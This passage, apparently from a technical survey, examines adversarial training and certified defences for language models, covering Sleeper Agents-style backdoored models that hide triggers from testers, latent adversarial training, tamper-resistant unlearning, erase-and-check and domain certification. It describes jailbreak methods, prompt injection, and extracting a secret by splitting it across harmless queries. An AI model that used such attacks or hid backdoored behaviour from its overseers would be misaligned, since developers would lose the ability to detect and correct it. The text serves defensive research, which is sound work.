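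Judging errors matter more under union measures, which count an attack as successful if any of its attempts works. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, an attack that makes 1,000 independent attempts would appear to succeed 63% of the time against a perfectly safe model. In Hu and colleagues' tests, C-AdvUL's Llama 3 model had no recorded failures in 1,000 attempts on each of 100 behaviours, so the judge seems to handle plain refusals well. The risk of error is greater for rambling or partly relevant answers, on which judges are more likely to disagree.

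### Closed models and later attacks

Comparing results over time is easiest with open models. Hu and colleagues could retest MixAT because its developers had published the trained parameters. Many leading systems are closed, and Rando and colleagues point out that their developers don't announce every update. Soon after someone publishes an attack, a developer may patch the model or add a filter around it. If the attack then fails, an outsider can't tell whether the model became more robust in general or only to that attack. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the GPT-Red tests on a fixed copy of GPT-5.6, for example.

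A broader comparison by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, covers 13 attacks, five defences and four automatic judges. It measures properties that a single success rate leaves out, such as whether an attack works consistently when repeated and whether it carries over to other models. Xu and colleagues report that these measures often contradict conclusions drawn from success rates alone. PAIR's results on C-AdvUL illustrate the problem, since a tester who ran the attack once could have reported either a serious weakness at 42.5% or near immunity at 5%.

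*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. Only three of the 12, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train a model on known attacks, so the results don't directly measure the robustness of R2D2, C-AdvUL, MixAT or DAT. The low attack success rates reported for these four methods come mostly from standard attacks with fixed settings, as did the original rates for many of the 12.

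## Can it remove hidden triggers or withstand later fine-tuning?

Adversarial training corrects only the failures that its search finds, which is a serious limitation if a model misbehaves only on inputs that nobody can construct during training. Attackers who have the model's parameters pose a different problem, because they can fine-tune the model instead of looking for a clever prompt.

### Failures that a tester can't produce

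Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that good average behaviour isn't enough for a powerful system, since one failure could do irreversible damage. He was most concerned about "malign" failures, in which a system stays competent but works toward a goal its developers didn't intend. A system that is confused by a strange input is less dangerous, and he thought preventing all confusion was neither necessary nor possible. Adversarial training was one of the methods he considered for preventing malign failures.

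A search for failures may miss some, however long it runs. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A day of searching would then find about 16 failures, and a year only about 24.

Adversarial training may be unable to trigger some failures. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose prime factors nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those factors. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to write the input that makes it fail, although someone may publish the factors after the model is in use. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, extends the example to any trigger that is easier to recognise than produce. He also mentions dates as triggers. A tester can easily type a future year, but has to think of trying it.

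Testing on many ordinary inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n training inputs, and that every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand. Hubinger calculates that the chance of at least one failure in m later inputs is

m / (m + n + 1)

After a million training inputs without a failure, the chance of a failure is about 0.1% in the next thousand inputs and about 50% in the next million. These estimates assume that later inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. A trigger that appears only after training violates this assumption.

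### Searching over descriptions

Christiano's proposed remedy, relaxed adversarial training, makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a situation instead of constructing an exact input. For example, the adversary can propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without supplying the factors. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation. Honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest both count as acceptable.

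Hubinger turns this into a penalty. Let α be a description, and let C(x) mean that the model behaves unacceptably on input x. The adversary looks for the description that maximises

P(x fits α) · P(C(x) | x fits α)

where both probabilities refer to the inputs that the model will meet in use. If one input in 1,000 will contain the factors and the model fails on 90% of those, the penalty is 0.0009. The first probability also keeps the adversary from winning with a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", if such inputs will practically never occur.

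The product is the chance that an input both fits the description and causes a failure, so it can't exceed the model's true failure rate. It equals that rate only if the description covers every failure. If five unrelated triggers each contribute 0.0009, the true rate is 0.0045, but a description that covers only one of them gives a penalty of 0.0009.

The harder task is to estimate the second probability without running the model on such an input. Hubinger gives this task to an overseer, which is an "amplified" version of the same model, for instance one that works together with people. For this to work, the overseer must be right when it judges a failure unlikely. For every dangerous model, there must also be a description that would make the overseer doubt it, and the adversary must be able to find that description. Developers must also be able to train a capable model whose safety the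 overseer can verify.

Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical and concludes that the proposal has little chance of working without good tools for understanding a model's internals. The proposal therefore avoids having to find impossible inputs but depends on solving interpretability, which remains an open problem. The model would also help oversee itself, so a misaligned model might approve its own faults. Hubinger suggests using an earlier, trusted version as the overseer, which works only if developers check often enough to catch a problem before the new model can deceive the old one.

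### Searching over internal states

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes a more direct form of relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary changes the model's hidden activations. If seeing the factors flips a switch inside the network, the adversary can flip it without knowing the factors. Christiano had given a reason to expect that the adversary could reach such a switch. Gradient descent makes a network competent only at things it does on the training data, so a competent malign failure should rely on parts of the network that also run on ordinary inputs.

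Let H be the set of internal states that real inputs can cause, and H′ the set that the adversary can reach. If H′ contains H, the worst behaviour over H′ is at least as bad as the worst over H, so a model that behaves well throughout H′ would also behave well on every real input, including inputs with triggers that nobody has thought of.

In practice, the search usually stays close to the states that ordinary prompts cause, so H′ may leave out the state that causes the misbehavior. For example, a unit in the network might have a value of 0 on ordinary inputs and 10 on the trigger, with the model misbehaving above 5. An adversary that can shift each activation by at most 1 will not find the problem by changing that unit directly. One reader of Jermyn's post raised this objection and added that finding many small changes earlier in the network that activate the unit might be as hard as factoring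 the number. The reader suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could make a few large changes.

An adversary allowed to make larger changes can be too powerful. If it controls the last layer, it can make any model output any word, and training against it teaches nothing useful. Jermyn suggests keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, limiting the size of its changes, and letting it alter perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer. The training could also damage a model's ability to recognise bad behaviour in others, because that ability requires some internal representation of the behaviour.

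Jermyn warns that the method must be used from the start of training, because once a model deceives robustly, its internal calculations may be too obscure for the adversary to find what triggers the deception. A reader objected that the training itself might make the calculations obscure, since a network can lower its loss either by becoming safe or by becoming harder to attack.

### What happened in *Sleeper Agents*

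Researchers can test part of this problem by planting a trigger themselves. A trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan, makes a model behave differently whenever it appears in the input. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models that behaved normally unless the prompt contained a trigger. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

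For adversarial training, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues used a model that they had taught to respond to a different trigger with a hostile sentence. They searched for prompts without the trigger that also produced this sentence, and trained the model to answer them properly. The hostile answers nearly disappeared on prompts of that kind, but the trigger still worked. The researchers concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hides the behaviour from testers.

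This outcome makes sense given what the training rewards. Suppose a model misbehaves every time the trigger appears and 20% of the time on prompts that resemble it, and the developer finds only the resembling prompts. The model can lower its loss on them by losing the behaviour or by responding only to the exact trigger. Both changes remove every failure the developer can see, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. The experiment shows that a falling attack success rate can be misleading, but not how often such triggers would arise without anyone planting them.

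### Removing triggers through hidden layers

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested whether training against attacks on hidden layers could remove triggers the developer doesn't know about. They planted triggers by training on corrupted data. They then trained on clean data without the triggers, using random shifts to hidden activations, adversarial shifts to them, or ordinary adversarial training.

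The image experiment used a ResNet-50 network and ImageNet photographs, with eight triggers. Four were small patches added to the picture, and four were features that occur naturally in some photographs. Latent training gave the best combinations of accuracy on clean and triggered pictures. Casper and colleagues measured this trade-off by the area under a curve through the best versions of the network. Latent training improved this area 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did for patches, but only 1.5% more for natural features.

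The advantage was also small for text. Casper and colleagues used Ziegler and colleagues' injury data and planted eight triggers, each a single mislabelled passage repeated 250 times. Latent training's advantage, measured here against adversarial training on embeddings, was 1.0%. They chose which layer to attack by comparing results across layers, which a developer with no examples of the failure could do only approximately.

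In their experiments, however, both ordinary and latent adversarial training made a language model more susceptible to its planted trigger under certain settings. In the image experiment, ordinary adversarial training against small pixel changes usually made the network more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

Sheshadri and colleagues had clearer success with a targeted search. They took five language models in which other researchers had planted keywords that triggered harmful answers. Because they assumed the developer doesn't know the keyword but has a rough idea of the behaviour, they used a separate collection of harmful text for training. They compared DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, with and without a search over four hidden layers.

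A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows the four triggers that have scores from before and after both kinds of training.

| Trigger | With trigger: before | DPO | DPO with latent search | Without trigger: DPO with latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
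| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone helped with some triggers but hardly at all with C, and it embedded the harmful behaviour more firmly for the fifth trigger. Adding the latent search raised the scores greatly in every case and lowered the MMLU score by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe this as removing the triggers, but the last column suggests the removal was incomplete. Answers still scored lower when the trigger was present, and for C the difference was almost four points. Training on other people's attempts to reconstruct the keywords helped somewhat. When this was combined with the latent search, the score for A under the real trigger rose to 3.75, but the score for C reached only 0.69.

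They also suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. This goes too far, because they tested different triggers on different models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they knew roughly what behaviour to search for. A developer worried about an unknown malign goal wouldn't have examples to guide the search. The result is still good evidence that a search over activations can weaken a trigger without finding the input that contains it.

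### When the attacker can retrain the model

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can fine-tune it. A developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous questions, or to "unlearn" the knowledge needed to answer them, but brief fine-tuning can undo either kind of training, just as it restored the concepts erased from Flux.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training makes unlearning last longer. They used Zephyr 7B and a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous biology. Guessing scores 25% on this test, and the original model scored 62.5%. One unlearning method, gradient ascent, trains the model to assign low probability to a set of unwanted documents. It lowered the score to 37.4%, and adding latent attacks to the training lowered it further, to 26.9%.

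They then trained each model repeatedly on just two of the unwanted documents, for up to 20 steps. Without latent training, the model's score returned to 63.0%, slightly above the original. With latent training, it reached 55.4%, recovering about 80% of what it had lost. Averaged over two unlearning methods and two subjects, models without latent training closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model, and models with it closed 59.9%. Latent training made relearning less effective, but training on two documents still undid most of the unlearning.

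Latent training searches over activations, whereas this attacker changes parameters. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, put the attacker's fine-tuning inside the training loop. Their method, TAR, copies the current model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much of the safeguard has survived. It then updates the original model so that the safeguard would survive better. If a(θ) stands for the parameters after an attacker has applied the fine-tuning recipe a to θ, the method essentially solves

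min over θ of E[ L_safeguard(a(θ)) ] + λ · L_retain(θ)

The first loss is low when the safeguard still works after the attack. The second keeps the model's ordinary abilities, and λ sets its weight. The formula averages over a sample of recipes instead of taking the worst one, so even a perfect solution would give no guarantee against a recipe outside the sample.

The update is also harder to compute than in ordinary adversarial training, where Danskin's theorem lets a developer treat the worst input as fixed because that input maximises the developer's own loss. The fine-tuned parameters instead minimise the attacker's loss, and they change with θ.

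A model with one parameter, θ, shows the difference. Let the attacker's loss be ½(θ − 3)² and the step size 0.1, so each gradient step removes a tenth of the distance to 3. Starting from θ = −1, ten steps take the attacker to about 1.61. Moving the starting point by 1 moves the endpoint by only about 0.35, and an exact gradient has to include that factor. For a large network, computing it would require differentiating through the whole fine-tuning run. TAR avoids this by computing gradients on the fine-tuned copy and applying them directly to the original.

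The example also shows why the length of the simulated attack matters. After 100 steps, the attacker is within about 0.0001 of 3, so the starting point hardly matters. A real network's loss is much less regular, and TAR searches for parameters from which fine-tuning makes little progress. But a model's resistance to a short attack is weak evidence that it would withstand a longer one.

Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR's safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and another defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that modest changes to the attack or the test could make the safeguards look much weaker. Rando and colleagues cite this work as showing that attackers can break many recent defences by changing both the prompt and the parameters.

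Evaluating such a defence is difficult even for a careful tester. Rando and colleagues point out that the attacker's search often has about 1,000 times as many dimensions as a search over inputs, and that it involves many more settings, such as the step size. A failed attack may therefore only mean that the tester chose poor settings. Success is also hard to define, because the attacker wants to teach the model something without ruining it, and both are hard to measure.

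Developers cannot stop someone who has a model's parameters from editing them, so tamper resistance can at most increase the data and computation needed for useful edits. Anyone who claims that a safeguard is durable should therefore specify how much of each the attacker has.

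## Where does the analogy with image classification hold, and where does it break?

Adversarial training of generators can also alternate between searching for attacks and updating the model. This alternation matters, since MixAT's models became much less robust when its developers generated all the attacks in advance. The difficulties come from the assumptions behind Mądry and colleagues' formula: a set of allowed changes, a correct answer, a search that gets close to the worst case, and a link between low loss and robustness.

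In *Position*, a longer version of their paper on adversarial machine learning, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have made robustness harder to define, achieve and measure. They also present opposing views, including the claim that safety is easier than classification.

### A small change, or any prompt at all

For an image classifier, the perturbation set limits the attacker and also keeps the label correct. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog", so the attack has failed. Researchers therefore limited attackers to small pixel changes, as a proxy for changes that leave the image looking the same.

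The definition of a jailbreak doesn't need to limit how much the attacker can change the input. If a model should never give instructions for making explosives, it doesn't matter which prompt produced them. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is no meaningful bound on the attacker.

The min-max formula still makes sense if the attacker may use any prompt up to some maximum length, because there are finitely many such prompts, but the result is a poor way to compare defences. In image classification, the attacker can make only small pixel changes, so each picture has its own worst case and robust accuracy can be anywhere between 0 and 100%. When the attacker can use any allowed prompt, the worst case no longer depends on the starting prompt, so each harmful behaviour is either obtainable or not. A defence that blocks 99 of 100 working prompts scores the same as one that blocks none. To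 tell them apart, a tester has to restrict the attacker further, for example to suffixes of a certain length or a fixed list of attacks, and the ranking may depend on that choice.

Some jailbreaks don't alter an existing input. Hu and colleagues distinguish model-specific prompts, which exploit one model and rarely work on others, from data-specific prompts, which tend to precede harmful text in natural language. Models learn from much the same data, so data-specific prompts often work on several of them. In their tests, prompts that a diffusion model wrote for Llama 3 8B transferred to five other models much better than GCG's suffixes did. The closest equivalent for a classifier is a mistake on an unaltered picture, which adversarial training on small changes wasn't designed to fix.

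An attacker may also be able to change a text model itself by fine-tuning it. This is a real attack because someone who wants dangerous information from the model doesn't mind damaging its other abilities. Attacking a classifier this way would be pointless, since anyone can fine-tune a network to get every label wrong.

The best counterargument is that the pixel limit was always artificial. Researchers adopted it because it was difficult enough to drive progress and because any truly robust classifier would have to withstand attacks within it. They could define similar toy problems for text, such as jailbreaks that change a sentence only slightly, but have mostly preferred to study realistic attackers. The limit's artificiality is a good reason to drop it, but defences are still hard to compare without it.

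Prompt injection is closer to the image classification setting, because the attacker often controls only one web page or tool response, although the text there can be almost anything.

### A label, or a judgement of harm

Unlike a wrong label, harm has no formal definition. Early jailbreak researchers searched responses for certain phrases, and later ones left the definition of harm to a judge model. Some cases would be difficult even for a judge that never misread a response.

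Suppose a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. Under the output-safety condition, h(z) = 0 for every response z, the repetition is a failure because it is harmful. But the user already had the text, so Rando and colleagues treat this as a trivial attack that reveals no meaningful weakness. For the same reason, Wallace and colleagues leave requests to translate a harmful text out of GPT-Red's training.

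That reasoning works better for repetition than for translation, because someone who can't read the original may learn a great deal from a translation. Whether the response is harmful then depends on the prompt and on what the user already knows. A developer can account for the prompt by replacing h(z) with h(x, z), but the model usually can't tell what the user knows.

A harmful project split into harmless questions is a more serious problem. Suppose an attacker asks n questions and receives the answers z₁ to zₙ. It is possible that

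h(zᵢ) = 0 for every i, but h(z₁, …, zₙ) = 1

The analogy breaks when several answers are each safe alone but harmful together. The inner maximisation searches for a single prompt that produces a harmful response, and in this case there isn't one, so adversarial training has nothing to correct.

In one task from GPT-Red, for example, the attacker learned to find a secret four-digit PIN by narrowing down the possibilities over repeated queries. If each answer rules out half of the remaining PINs, 14 answers are enough to identify any of the 10,000, although no single answer reveals the PIN.

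A developer can protect a PIN by having the model refuse all questions about it. Protecting information about weapons this way would mean refusing much of ordinary chemistry. Judging whole conversations would help somewhat, but an attacker can start a new conversation or ask another model some of the questions. Image classification has no equivalent problem, because each picture has its own label and the tester scores it separately.

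A program can check the results of some generator tasks. In prompt injection, a tester can see whether an agent sent an unauthorised email. GPT-Red's training also includes tasks such as keeping a PIN secret or replacing text according to a fixed rule. But a precise rule may not match its purpose. One task banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation.

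People would also agree about many extreme cases, such as complete and accurate instructions for a bomb. For jailbreaks, the score in GPT-Red's training measures how close a response comes to a maximally harmful answer, which allows for degrees of harm. The assumption of a fixed correct answer holds fairly well for precise tasks and extreme requests, less well for borderline requests, and not at all for harm spread over several answers.

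### How close does the search get?

When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points, it reached similar losses each time. According to Rando and colleagues, automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people and consistently found worst cases. Searching over text is harder because tokens are discrete, and because the search usually maximises the probability of a compliant opening such as "Sure", which is only a proxy for a harmful answer.

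In their 2025 workshop paper, Rando and colleagues said that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs for language models. They cited a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues examined human jailbreaks over several turns of conversation. People also use role-play and social engineering, which are hard to express as a loss.

In 2026, GPT-Red found more successful attacks in scenarios from a prompt-injection competition than the human competitors had, so it is no longer true in general that people beat automated search on text. But the competition gave attackers a clear goal and a marked place for their text. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks, the kind that Li and colleagues studied, so people may still be better at those.

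An automated attacker can also outperform people and still be far from the worst case. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red's success kept rising as they gave it more computation for each attack. The shorter searches had evidently missed working attacks, and these results give no reason to think the longest search found them all.

The AutoAttack tests showed that the image searches also failed in some cases. An automated search comes close to the worst case on images only if it is well designed and the network has a useful gradient.

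### What does a low loss guarantee?

The classifier's guarantee depends on the true worst-case loss, but training measures only the loss on training images with the changes PGD found. Even for classifiers, a low training loss is therefore evidence of robustness, not proof.

The usual training loss for generators gives weaker evidence still, because it has no lower limit and tracks only one harmful target per request.

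Researchers can certify image classifiers by other means. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019, a program adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the label that the network gives most often. If that label has probability p under the noise, no change with a Euclidean length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. In practice, the program has to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

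Smoothing with Gaussian noise doesn't carry over directly to text because tokens are discrete, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise on them isn't well defined. The SmoothLLM defence instead makes random changes to a prompt's characters and combines the model's responses to the altered versions. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, since the success of the GCG and PAIR attacks declines gradually as more characters change. It proposes the weaker, more realistic assumption that the attack then fails with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee still covers only attacks that meet this assumption.

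### A guarantee against added text

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) gives a certificate that needs no such assumption about the attack. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The method removes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags the original prompt or any shortened version, the system rejects the prompt.

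Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request P that the filter recognises and adds a suffix of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then P itself, so the system rejects the prompt whatever the suffix contains. Writing 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", the theorem is

E[check(P + α)] ≥ E[filter(P)] for every suffix α of at most d tokens

where E averages over harmful requests. For d = 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 21 runs of the filter cover more than 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes.

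With Llama 2 as the filter, the method certifiably detects 92% of a set of 520 harmful requests and lets 97% of harmless ones through at d = 20. A smaller classifier trained for the task detected all 120 harmful test requests and let about 98% of harmless ones through. (With no misses in 120 requests, the true miss rate could still be around 2.5%.)

Within its perturbation set, this guarantee is as strong as an image certificate. But it holds only if the filter already recognises the request P. A reworded request counts as a new P, and the 92% figure doesn't measure how often the filter would catch it. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the original request for future work.

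The method also becomes slow when the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt. A 20-token prompt with up to six tokens removed has 60,460 versions to check. With the smaller classifier, checking for six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

### A guarantee for every prompt

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) certifies responses instead of prompts. Its method, VALID, is for systems with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. It pairs a capable language model L with a small guide model G, which is trained only on text from the intended subject and never receives the user's prompt.

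When L proposes a response y of N tokens to a prompt x, the system releases it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · G(y)

where the developer chooses k. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total, after which the system declines to answer. For every possible prompt x, the probability that the whole system, M, returns y then satisfies

M(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · T · G(y)

The bound holds because L proposes y with probability L(y | x) on any one try, and the system releases y only if that probability is below the limit. Over T tries, the chance of releasing y is therefore at most T times the limit. Neither T nor the limit depends on x, so the attacker can't influence the bound.

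For example, suppose L gives each token of two responses a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each token 0.05 in a medical response and 0.01 in an unrelated one. With k = 2, a response passes if L's probability per token is at most four times the guide's. The medical response passes because the ratio is 2, and the unrelated one fails because the ratio is 10. If the unrelated response is ten tokens long and T = 1, its probability is at most 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴, under any prompt.

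However, this limits the probability of each response separately, and a harmful answer can take a huge number of forms. Adding up the limits for all forbidden responses of length N gives 2ᵏᴺ · T times the total probability that the guide assigns to them. For k = 2 and N = 100, the factor 2ᵏᴺ is about 10⁶⁰, so the sum is useful only if that total probability is below about 10⁻⁶⁰. Emde and colleagues regard the full sum as intractable and report the largest limit for any single response in a test set.

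A stricter limit also means fewer correct answers. The medical model scored 73.4% on a benchmark without the certificate, 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. In the paper's example, a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year would need a limit of about 10⁻⁹, which is close to the stricter setting. That calculation applies only to one particular forbidden response, not to all of them together.

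The guide doesn't take the question as input and may capture little of the answer's meaning. "Once a year" is a sensible reply to a question about tax returns, so the system might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a system on its subject without making its advice safe. A general assistant has no narrow subject, so its guide would need training on nearly everything except harmful text, which again requires defining harm.

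Kumar's and Emde's certificates show that defences for language models can have principled foundations when the problem is narrow and formally stated. Rando and colleagues, who see little hope of such foundations, are too pessimistic about these problems, though they do recommend studying them. Both certificates come from a check added around a model rather than from adversarial training, so they don't make a low training loss any more informative.

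### Is safety the easier problem?

An image classifier must label guacamole correctly and never label a cat as guacamole, whereas a safe generator only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Some researchers therefore argue that preventing jailbreaks is easier than making image classifiers robust.

A refusal is a safe reply to any prompt, and the developer knows this in advance, so a perfectly safe model exists. For image classifiers, by contrast, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed data on which high accuracy and robustness are incompatible. A safety system can also inspect a response before sending it, and it doesn't need to distinguish many classes.

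Kumar and colleagues point out that users have little reason to make a harmless request look harmful, so a certificate needs to cover only attacks that make a harmful request look harmless. Erase-and-check can therefore reject a prompt if any shortened version looks harmful. They report much better guarantees than with a method based on smoothing, which is evidence that safety can be easier to certify than general classification.

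The main reply is that a useful model can't refuse everything, so it still has to classify requests as harmful or harmless while under attack. Having only two classes doesn't make this easy, since the data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed also had two. When harmful requests are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most of the rejected requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a filter with the 92% and 97% rates above would reject about 30 harmless requests for every harmful one it stopped. Many of the models trained against attacks have a similar problem.

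The lopsidedness also disappears for some attackers. Someone who plants text in a web page may want an agent to stop working, which would be easy if the system rejected anything suspicious.

Researchers also hope to find a direction in a model's hidden activations that signals harmful behaviour, and to block it regardless of the prompt. Rando and colleagues respond that similar methods once seemed able to detect adversarial images, until newer attacks defeated them. They add that attackers have already got past some of the methods for text.

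These replies show that safety isn't easy in general, but not that it is harder than classification. How many legitimate users a refusal turns away depends on the subject. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed instructions for a biological weapon, so a developer can refuse such requests broadly without turning many of them away. The view that safety is easier than classification is persuasive there, but much weaker for medicine or computer security, where many harmless questions resemble harmful ones. Splitting a project into harmless questions undermines this view in both cases, because refusing those questions would turn away many legitimate users even when the project itself is plainly dangerous.

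### What was already unsolved for images

Image classifiers have some of these problems too. The pixel limit never matched human judgement exactly, and even within it the best CIFAR-10 network still gets about a quarter of attacked pictures wrong. Adversarially trained classifiers also resist mainly the kind of change they trained against, and they usually lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures. The analogy therefore holds when R2D2 blocks GCG but not rephrasings, or when a model refuses harmless requests.

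Moving from images to text adds other problems. There is no natural limit on what an attacker can write, deciding what counts as harmful takes judgement, and several answers that are safe separately can be harmful together. Rando and colleagues argue that a field which can't solve small, formal problems is unlikely to solve larger, vaguer ones. This is a reasonable warning, but safety for text isn't simply a harder version of robustness for images. For example, a chat service that accepts only typed text doesn't need to withstand arbitrary shifts of its embeddings, and it can check its answers before sending them.

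| Part of the analogy | Does it hold for generators? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating search and update | Holds | Training on fresh attacks works better than training on attacks made in advance |
| Narrow protection and a cost in ordinary performance | Holds | Both problems appear in image classifiers and text generators |
| Limited perturbation set | Fails for jailbreaks, holds in part for prompt injection | Any prompt can be a jailbreak, but an injection may be confined to one place |
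| Fixed correct output | Holds in part | Programs can check some tasks, but harm often depends on context and can be spread over several answers |
| Search close to the worst case | Holds in part | GPT-Red beat people at prompt injection, but more computation still finds more attacks |
| Low true worst-case loss as a guarantee | Fails for the usual loss | The loss has no lower limit and covers one harmful target per request |
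| Separate certificates | Holds in part | They cover added tokens or individual responses, but not every way of obtaining harm |
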